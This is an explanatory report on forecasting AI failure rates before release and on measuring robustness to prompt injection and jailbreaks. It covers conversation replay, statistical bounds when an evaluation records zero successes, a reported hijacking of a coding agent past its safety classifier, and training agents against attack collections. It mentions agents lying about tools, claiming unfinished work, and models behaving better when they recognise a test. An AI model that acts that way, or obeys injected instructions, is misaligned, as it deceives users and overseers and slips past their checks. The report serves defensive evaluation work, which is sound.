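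To find the source of the simulation's errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the users' messages came from real conversations with the same model, any remaining error had to come from differences between the replay system and the real product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay system, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. That is encouraging for future versions of the method, but the actual forecast still predicted far too little calculator hacking.

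Williams and colleagues registered their predictions before the release, revised them after the release but before seeing the outcomes, and corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. The p-value for the comparison with challenging prompts went from 0.13 to 0.006 and then to 0.047. The researchers say the final result should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the data.

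The observed rate can also change over time. For the typical kind of failure, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. A forecast therefore needs a measurement period, which for GPT-5.4 was the second and third weeks after release.

Models seldom recognise replayed conversations as tests. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and nearly all conventional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a conventional evaluation will underestimate its rate of bad behaviour.

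Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair initially chose the imitation 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent after the imitating model received the original session, the code as it was at the time, and records of past tool responses. A rate of 50 percent would mean that the two were indistinguishable.

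In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimated before release that about 0.056 percent of the model's responses would break the company's harassment policy. The estimate leaves out the other safeguards around the model, so a lower rate in the finished product would not mean the forecast was wrong. OpenAI also warns that the method is experimental and sometimes has significant biases.

### The WildChat check

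Outsiders have no access to private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether they could use public conversations instead. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million from 2023 and 2024 whose participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to publication. They replayed these conversations with five newer OpenAI models, graded the responses for 19 kinds of failure, and compared the failure rates with those in production.

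For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by a factor of roughly 3 on average. Across all five models, 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.2, and the correlation was 0.65. If the line relates the logarithm of the production rate to that of the WildChat rate, a failure ten times as common in WildChat was typically about 16 times as common in production.

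This is a good result for conversations that were two to three years old, but a buyer can't use it to choose a model, because much of the correlation comes from differences between kinds of failure. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models separately for each kind. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which is well above chance but leaves many pairs in the wrong order. Williams and colleagues, who analyzed three of the models, used WildChat to identify the better of two models 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Rates estimated from recent private conversations were more accurate, off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for WildChat.

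The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of failure connected with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report raw ratio errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. This can't be a typical error, because they also report an average of 3.6 for a group of eight kinds that includes all six. A few extreme ratios, perhaps where one of the rates was close to zero, probably account for most of the difference. The likelihood-based score, which is less sensitive to such cases, was also significantly worse for these six. This is not surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, but it means the method is weakest for the systems most exposed to prompt injection.

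Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, had also scored 11 of these models, and the two rankings of those 11 had a correlation of 0.97. This result shows that the two tests agree, but it doesn't show that either predicts real failures, because no production data from the other companies were available. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may be measuring a model's general quality.

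### Why attackers break the method

Most of the failures in these studies happen without an attack, such as when the model invents a fact or claims to have done something it hasn't. Some users did try to obtain forbidden content, but the replayed conversations contain only what they tried on an older model.

A model's failure rate in use is its chance of failing on each input, averaged over the inputs it receives. Replay measures the new model's chance of failing on past inputs. This is reasonable for ordinary users, because people who want a recipe or help with a spreadsheet don't choose their questions based on the model's weaknesses. Attackers choose inputs that target those weaknesses, and they change their inputs when the model changes.

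Suppose a replay predicts two harmful responses per 100,000. After the release, someone discovers a jailbreak that works on the new model 90 percent of the time, and soon one message in 1,000 uses it. These messages add 90 harmful responses per 100,000, which brings the observed rate to 92, or 46 times the forecast. The replay measured everything correctly, but the old conversations did not contain the jailbreak. Replaying a single response also leaves out attackers who adjust their next message after a refusal.

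Simulations can also miss rare weaknesses. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it describes the method as a complement to adversarial testing. Such rare weaknesses still matter because an attacker who finds one can use it every time, even though an ordinary user may never encounter it.

A comparable check of a robustness score would need new attackers. A developer could fix the goals and the number of tries, publish a predicted success rate before opening a bounty, and then compare the prediction with the participants' actual success rate.

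### None of 720 attempts

Sometimes the observed rate is zero. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

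When the observed rate p is zero, the usual formula for a confidence interval gives an interval from 0 to 0, because its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is also zero. Resampling the results works well for other rates but fails here too, because every new sample contains only zeros. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formula for small tests and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which keep a sensible width. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that Wilson intervals and Jeffreys intervals, a Bayesian type, did best on simulated pass-or-fail data.

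With no successes, the exact upper bound is easy to calculate. If each of n independent trials succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the p at which this chance falls to 5 percent,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n when n is large. As Kaur emphasises, the result depends on what counts as a trial.

| What counts as an independent trial | n | 95 percent upper bound |
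|---|---|---|
| Each attempt | 720 | 0.4% |
| Each scenario | 72 | 4.1% |
| The whole attack campaign | 1 | 95% |

The upper bound on the success rate is 0.4 percent if all the attempts are independent and 4.1 percent if only the scenarios are. Ten runs of the same scenario usually have similar results, so they contain less information than runs of ten different scenarios. If repeated runs are independent, 0.4 percent is a valid bound on the average success rate over these 72 scenarios. For new scenarios of the same kind, 4.1 percent is the safe figure, because it bounds the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which cannot be lower than the success rate of single attempts.

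The last row of the table concerns a different attacker. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the one before, has carried out only one trial. If one team developed all the attacks together, the attacks' failure is very weak evidence of what another team would achieve.

When runs of the same scenario are only partly alike, testers can estimate an effective number of trials,

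n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ),

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs and ρ = 0.1, the 720 attempts are worth about 379, and the bound is 0.8 percent. With ρ = 0.5 they are worth about 131, and it is 2.3 percent. Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers a model that lets the success rate vary between scenarios. Either way, the testers can't estimate ρ from results that are all zero. They could look at another system on which some of the same attacks worked.

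In Trajectory Labs' tests, 42 of 720 attacks (5.83 percent) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with automatic review switched on. The 95 percent Wilson interval is 4.3 to 7.8 percent if the attempts are independent, and about 2 to 14 percent if only the scenarios are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found a comparable difference on two popular benchmarks, where standard errors could more than triple once the calculation allowed for related questions.

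Unclear reporting can make such calculations impossible, as an example from Kaur shows. Anthropic reported harmful results on four of 328 prompts for Claude 2, which gives an interval of 0.3 to 3.1 percent per prompt. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users.

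*PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for agents, describes better practice. It gives the number of successes and attempts with a Wilson interval for its adaptive attacks, and resamples whole tasks when several attacks share a task. It reports technical failures separately and removes a result from the main table if they affect more than 5 percent of the runs.

A zero may also mean that the testers missed something. Williams and colleagues searched some 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The simple formula would give an upper bound of about 0.0004 percent. They claim a looser bound of about 0.003 percent, because they assume that their search might miss anything that occurs fewer than ten times and allow for up to ten new kinds at once.

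Even a correct bound doesn't show that auto mode prevented the attacks. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160, compared with none with auto mode, and the difference could easily be chance. The attacks were also optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not adapted to the models in the test. In a separate test by Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions, the classifier still missed 7 percent of them after Anthropic had improved it.

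### Four successes in five

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger ran a targeted attack against Opus 5 in auto mode. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the attack succeeded in 60 to 80 percent of runs, in small samples of five. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three of five, three of five and four of five.

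The exact 95 percent interval for four successes in five trials runs from 28 to 99 percent. Five trials are far too few to determine whether the attack works a third of the time or nearly always, but they are enough to rule out a rate near zero for this attack. If the true rate were 4.1 percent, which is the upper bound for new scenarios, the chance of four or more successes in five would be about 1 in 75,000.

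Both results can still be correct, because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs estimated the average success rate over a fixed set of attacks prepared for an older model, while Rehberger measured the success of one attack designed for the current system. Suppose one scenario in 1,000 contains an attack that works 70 percent of the time, and the others never work. The average success rate is then 0.07 percent, well below either bound, and a random sample of 72 scenarios has a 93 percent chance of containing no such attack. Someone who finds the attack can still succeed with it 70 percent of the time. The attack may also be of a kind that the test's designers would never have included, in which case the test sets no limit on its success rate, because zero successes are evidence only about attacks drawn in the same way.

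The 60 to 80 percent is also not an average across all attackers, because researchers publish attacks that work, and the three samples exclude any designs Rehberger may have tried and abandoned. Rehberger calls the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

Whether a result counts against a score depends on what the vendor predicted. The 720 failures support a prediction that attacks developed for an older model would seldom work, but Rehberger's first successful run was enough to refute a prediction that no prompt injection would succeed. Rehberger reports that Anthropic described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier that cannot guarantee security. Given that description, one would expect both a low average success rate and an occasional attack that usually works, and users with something valuable to protect should plan for such an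 attack.

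## Revising the test and the system after a mismatch

When an attack succeeds far more often than a score predicted, a developer can often restore the score by blocking that attack. This may do little for security, because the attacker can reword the attack and try again. The following cycle revises the test along with the system.

1. Reproduce the attack on the version that failed.
2. Find out which assumption behind the prediction was wrong: the goals, the attacker, the attacker's budget, the judge or the system version.
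3. Add a class of similar attacks to the test, not just the one that succeeded.
4. Write down a new prediction, then run the revised test on both the old system and the new one.
5. Keep some classes of attack out of training, and use them to check whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks.

### Finding the assumption that failed

A few failed reruns are not enough to dismiss a reported attack, because many attacks work only some of the time. Testers should also run the same task without the attack, since an agent may delete mail by mistake even when no one is attacking it.

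They can then change one condition at a time, starting with the cheapest checks.

| Assumption | Check | Revision if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Have people read the responses or logs behind both rates | Correct both rates |
| System version | Run the original test on the version that failed | Limit the old score to its own version |
| Budget | Count only successes within the number of tries in the prediction | Predict rates for larger budgets too |
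| Goals | Try the new attack on the original goals | Add the missing goals |
| Attacker | Compare the new attack with the old ones on the same goals, with equal tries | Add the attacker's technique |

More than one assumption can fail. Suppose a score predicted a success rate of 5 percent and attackers reached 15 percent. If reading the logs removes 2 percentage points from the gap and counting only the permitted tries removes another 3, the testers still have 5 points to explain. If attacks succeed less often than predicted, the testers should first check that the attacks worked properly.

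### Measuring how many techniques a test covers

A test can contain thousands of attacks that all work the same way. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) measure variety with a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Its six classes, which include social engineering and obfuscation, divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Technique coverage is the share of the 34 techniques with at least one successful injection.

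They explain the need for coverage with an inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a system survives the best attacker who uses only class c. If testers try only the classes in a set S, out of all classes C, then

lowest R_c in S ≥ lowest R_c in C.

Leaving a class of attacks out of the test can make the system look more robust than it is, but never less. General-purpose search doesn't reliably make up for the omission. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios, but an attacker restricted to one kind of injection in only 36 percent.

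The AutoPI tool writes an injection for every sub-technique, then uses a judge's feedback to revise those that fail. It can instead refine one known attack. The table compares both strategies with two rival tools on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The success rates are measured under the same limit on computing cost for every tool, but the rivals' technique counts come from longer runs.

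| Attack tool | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining a known attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, sweeping the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 |

The tool that broke the most scenarios had one of the narrowest ranges of successful attacks. More than 99 percent of Climbing the Hill's successful injections included a claim of authority.

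AutoPI's lead in coverage is less clear than it looks in the table. With 98 successes from each tool, the sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner. AutoPI also searches with the same taxonomy that defines the score. On a measure of text similarity that doesn't use the taxonomy, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI over the full set of scenarios, though AutoPI led on the scenarios that the benchmark's own attack had not broken.

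Coverage of successes is also hard to interpret for a robust system. No tool broke more than six of 97 scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5, so few techniques could appear among the successes. A developer who wants to support a robustness claim should list every technique the testers tried, with the number of attempts and successes for each.

### PIPETTE and the larger collection of attacks

Developers also train new versions of a model on successful attacks, so a narrow collection of them can leave gaps in the system as well as the test. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a larger collection produces a more robust agent. The researchers ran two reinforcement-learning attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39 percent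 and collected 4,282, although its settings allowed twice as many attempts.

He and colleagues then trained the model on each collection and tested the resulting models on 40 AgentDojo tasks. They used one fixed attack and two adaptive searches of up to about 250 tries per task. None of these three attacks had contributed to the training data. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three hijacked. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, while supervised training teaches it to copy recorded actions. The last column covers attacks from PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

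| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but this is not strong evidence that larger collections do harm. Two of the three differences are only one or two tasks, and chance would produce a gap as large as the third, 19 against 11, roughly one time in ten. The agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks also finished fewer ordinary tasks in that setup (54.64 percent compared with 60.82), which may partly explain why it was hijacked less often. The results show that breaking twice as many practice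 tasks gave no reliable advantage in training.

As in their earlier study of adaptive attacks, He and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. These rates therefore do not estimate how often attacks succeed on AgentDojo as a whole.

### Why repeated successes may teach so little

According to He and colleagues, the result is partly due to attack tools that find one technique and reuse it across tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these change the wording of attacks. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could earn its variety reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on such attacks may see thousands of examples of only a few techniques. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) suggests that when a vendor advertises that its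 agent faced thousands of successful attacks, it is worth asking how many were really the same attack.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's attackers also often settled on a narrow class of attacks when trained against one defender. Training them against several defenders with different strengths made them adapt to each defender's weaknesses.

PIPETTE rewards variety in technique instead of wording. A language model first describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out task details such as account numbers. A program turns each description into a vector x and approximates it as a weighted sum of a few of 32 shared components,

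x ≈ γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + … + γ₃₂d₃₂,

where each component d represents a technique and most of the weights γ are zero. For a new injection, the program selects the components that best reconstruct it. Another language model then rates how fully they explain it, which gives a score E between 0 and 1. The attack tool's extra reward is

S · (1 − E),

where S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A success that known techniques explain completely earns nothing extra, and one with E = 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing, however unusual it is. The program rebuilds the components every 25 training steps, so a new technique stops earning the extra reward once the tool has used it for a while.

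To test their explanation, He and colleagues measured how well the techniques in each tool's collection explained a family of attacks that none of the tools had used. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at an E of about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's collection stopped improving after the first two rebuilds.

The second half of PIPETTE trains the agent to make two checks before it acts: whether the latest data contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also rewards individual words in the agent's output. The reward is higher for words the model would be more likely to write when told to ignore the injection than when told to obey it. A single reward for the whole task is less specific and can teach an agent to give up whenever data looks suspicious. After training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 percent of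 ordinary tasks, up from 61.86 percent.

With both halves of PIPETTE in place, the more successful adaptive search hijacked one of the 40 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, down from seven without PIPETTE. It hijacked two on Qwen3.6-27B, down from 28, and four on GPT-OSS-20B, down from 37. These are large improvements, but the attacker was a model with only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE.

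The experiments also don't isolate the cause. PIPETTE drew 12 practice tasks at each training step and the other tools drew four, so some of its advantage may come from seeing more tasks. Nobody has checked the model that assigns E against human ratings. He and colleagues do not claim that low coverage is the only cause. They ran the cycle once, and a second round of attacks on the hardened agent could reveal weaknesses that the original model did not have.

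### Why a score expires

A new version of a model needs its own score, even if the change looks minor. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. The study used two attacks on each model: an adaptive tree search, which rewrites a request in response to the model's replies, and a persuasive rewording, tried only once. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it.

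| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that received a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The combined attack success rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled in the point release, Fable 5.1. Half of the attempts were single persuasive rewordings, so the rate doesn't measure adaptive attacks alone. The rewordings account for most of the rise in Fable 5.1.

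Part of that rise may come from the test. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and did not rerun Fable 5 with it. The model that guided the tree search and picked out possible successes for the judges also changed. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised both attacks' success rates about equally. But a stronger attacker might help most when it has only one try, since a search gives a weaker one several chances to improve. The new attacker is also unlikely to explain why tree search's success rate on child safety requests fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent. Running the new attacker on Fable 5 would separate changes in the model from changes in the test, which is why the revision cycle includes old systems.

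### Refusing more often and being more robust

Fable 5's better result against tree search came almost entirely from replying less often. An attack success rate is the product of two quantities:

ASR = share of attempts that receive a reply × success rate among those attempts.

For tree search, the table implies that the share of attempts receiving a reply fell from about 84 percent on Opus 4.8 to 52 percent on Fable 5. Among attempts that received a reply, the attack success rate barely changed, from 10.13 to 9.74 percent. For persuasion, that rate fell much further, from 3.07 to 0.69 percent.

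Not replying protects against a harmful request, so the lower overall rate is real. But Franco's test contained no harmless requests, so it does not show whether Fable 5 also refuses those more often. An empty reply may also have a technical cause, and this calculation counts a refusal in words as a reply.

The rates among attempts with a reply are also an imperfect measure of robustness, because each model replied to a different set of requests. Fable 5 may not have replied to the requests it was most vulnerable to. A fairer comparison would use only requests that all three models replied to and report how often each model refuses harmless requests on similar subjects.

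### Detecting a fit to known attacks

Training on known attacks can improve a score without helping against new ones. Let s be the attack success rate for families of attack used in training, u the rate for unseen families, and w the share of the test that comes from the trained families. The overall rate is

ASR = w · s + (1 − w) · u.

Suppose the attack success rate is 40 percent both for the attack families used in training (s) and for unseen families (u), and the trained families make up 80 percent of the test. If training cuts s to 2 percent and leaves u unchanged, the overall rate falls to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40, or 9.6 percent. The system appears about four times as robust, but an attacker who uses an unseen family still succeeds 40 percent of the time.

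Testers can detect this by comparing the gap u − s before and after training. In the example, the gap grows from 0 to 38 points. They need the earlier gap because unseen attacks may have been stronger or weaker from the start. Even if the gap widens, training may have lowered u as well as s, so testers should report both rates.

The split has to keep each family of attacks entirely in one part. If 5,000 attacks are rewordings of five techniques, a random fifth of the attacks will almost certainly include all five techniques, and a system that has learned only those techniques will do well on both parts.

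In their earlier work on the RETA defence, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks and on injections from RL-Hammer, most of which resembled two templates. Attack success fell on the training attacks but rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent on one unseen family. Average success across the attacks they classed as unseen still fell, from 33.3 to 19.6 percent. But the 33.3 percent starting average matches the one *PIPETTE* gives for five families, which include both templates. If both averages cover the same five families, part of the improvement came from attacks that resembled the training data.

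Wallace and colleagues separated training and test data more carefully for GPT-5.6. They trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, and all coding tasks for agents. The model resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of the attacks in these tests. It also resisted every attack in a collection that people wrote for a 2025 competition, after a manual check corrected one grading error.

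The perfect score mainly means that this collection is now too easy to reveal further progress, since Gray Swan's attacks still sometimes worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. The split between weak and strong attacks is limited in a different way, because GPT-Red wrote both.

### A log of three versions

The invented log below continues the example of the email agent, whose vendor predicted that attackers would reach at most 5 percent of 200 goals with ten tries per goal. Bounty participants reached 30 goals, or 15 percent, using a technique missing from the vendor's test (family C in the log). An outside team then wrote attacks using another technique, family D, and did not show them to the vendor. The testers ran every family on every version of the agent, including the old one.

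| | Version 3.2 | Version 3.3 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to training | Families A and B only | Added 2,000 rewordings of the bounty attacks | Added attacks using many techniques, but not D's |
| Families A and B | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Family C | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Family D, never in training | 16% | 15% | 8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 82% | 81% | 80% |

Version 3.3 lowered the attack success rate by 13 points on family C but by only one point on family D, a drop that could easily be chance. The gap between the two families grew from 1 point to 13, so the vendor had mostly taught the agent to recognise the bounty attacks. If the vendor looked only at family C, the problem would appear to be solved.

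Version 3.4 did not improve further on family C, but the rate on family D fell by 7 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 13 points. The agent completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before, so the improvement is unlikely to come from the agent doing less work.

The vendor should base its next prediction for unfamiliar attacks on family D's 8 percent, not family C's 2 percent. With 200 goals, the 95 percent interval for that rate runs from about 5 to 13 percent. That range accounts for chance in which goals were picked, but not in which attack technique was picked, and a different technique might succeed much more often. Testing several held-out families would give a more reliable forecast.

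Family D also becomes less useful each time the vendor sees its results. If the vendor builds ten candidate versions and releases the one with the lowest rate on family D, that rate will probably be too low, even though no version was trained on those attacks. The outside team should therefore write a new family before the next release, and the testers should run it on both version 3.4 and its successor.
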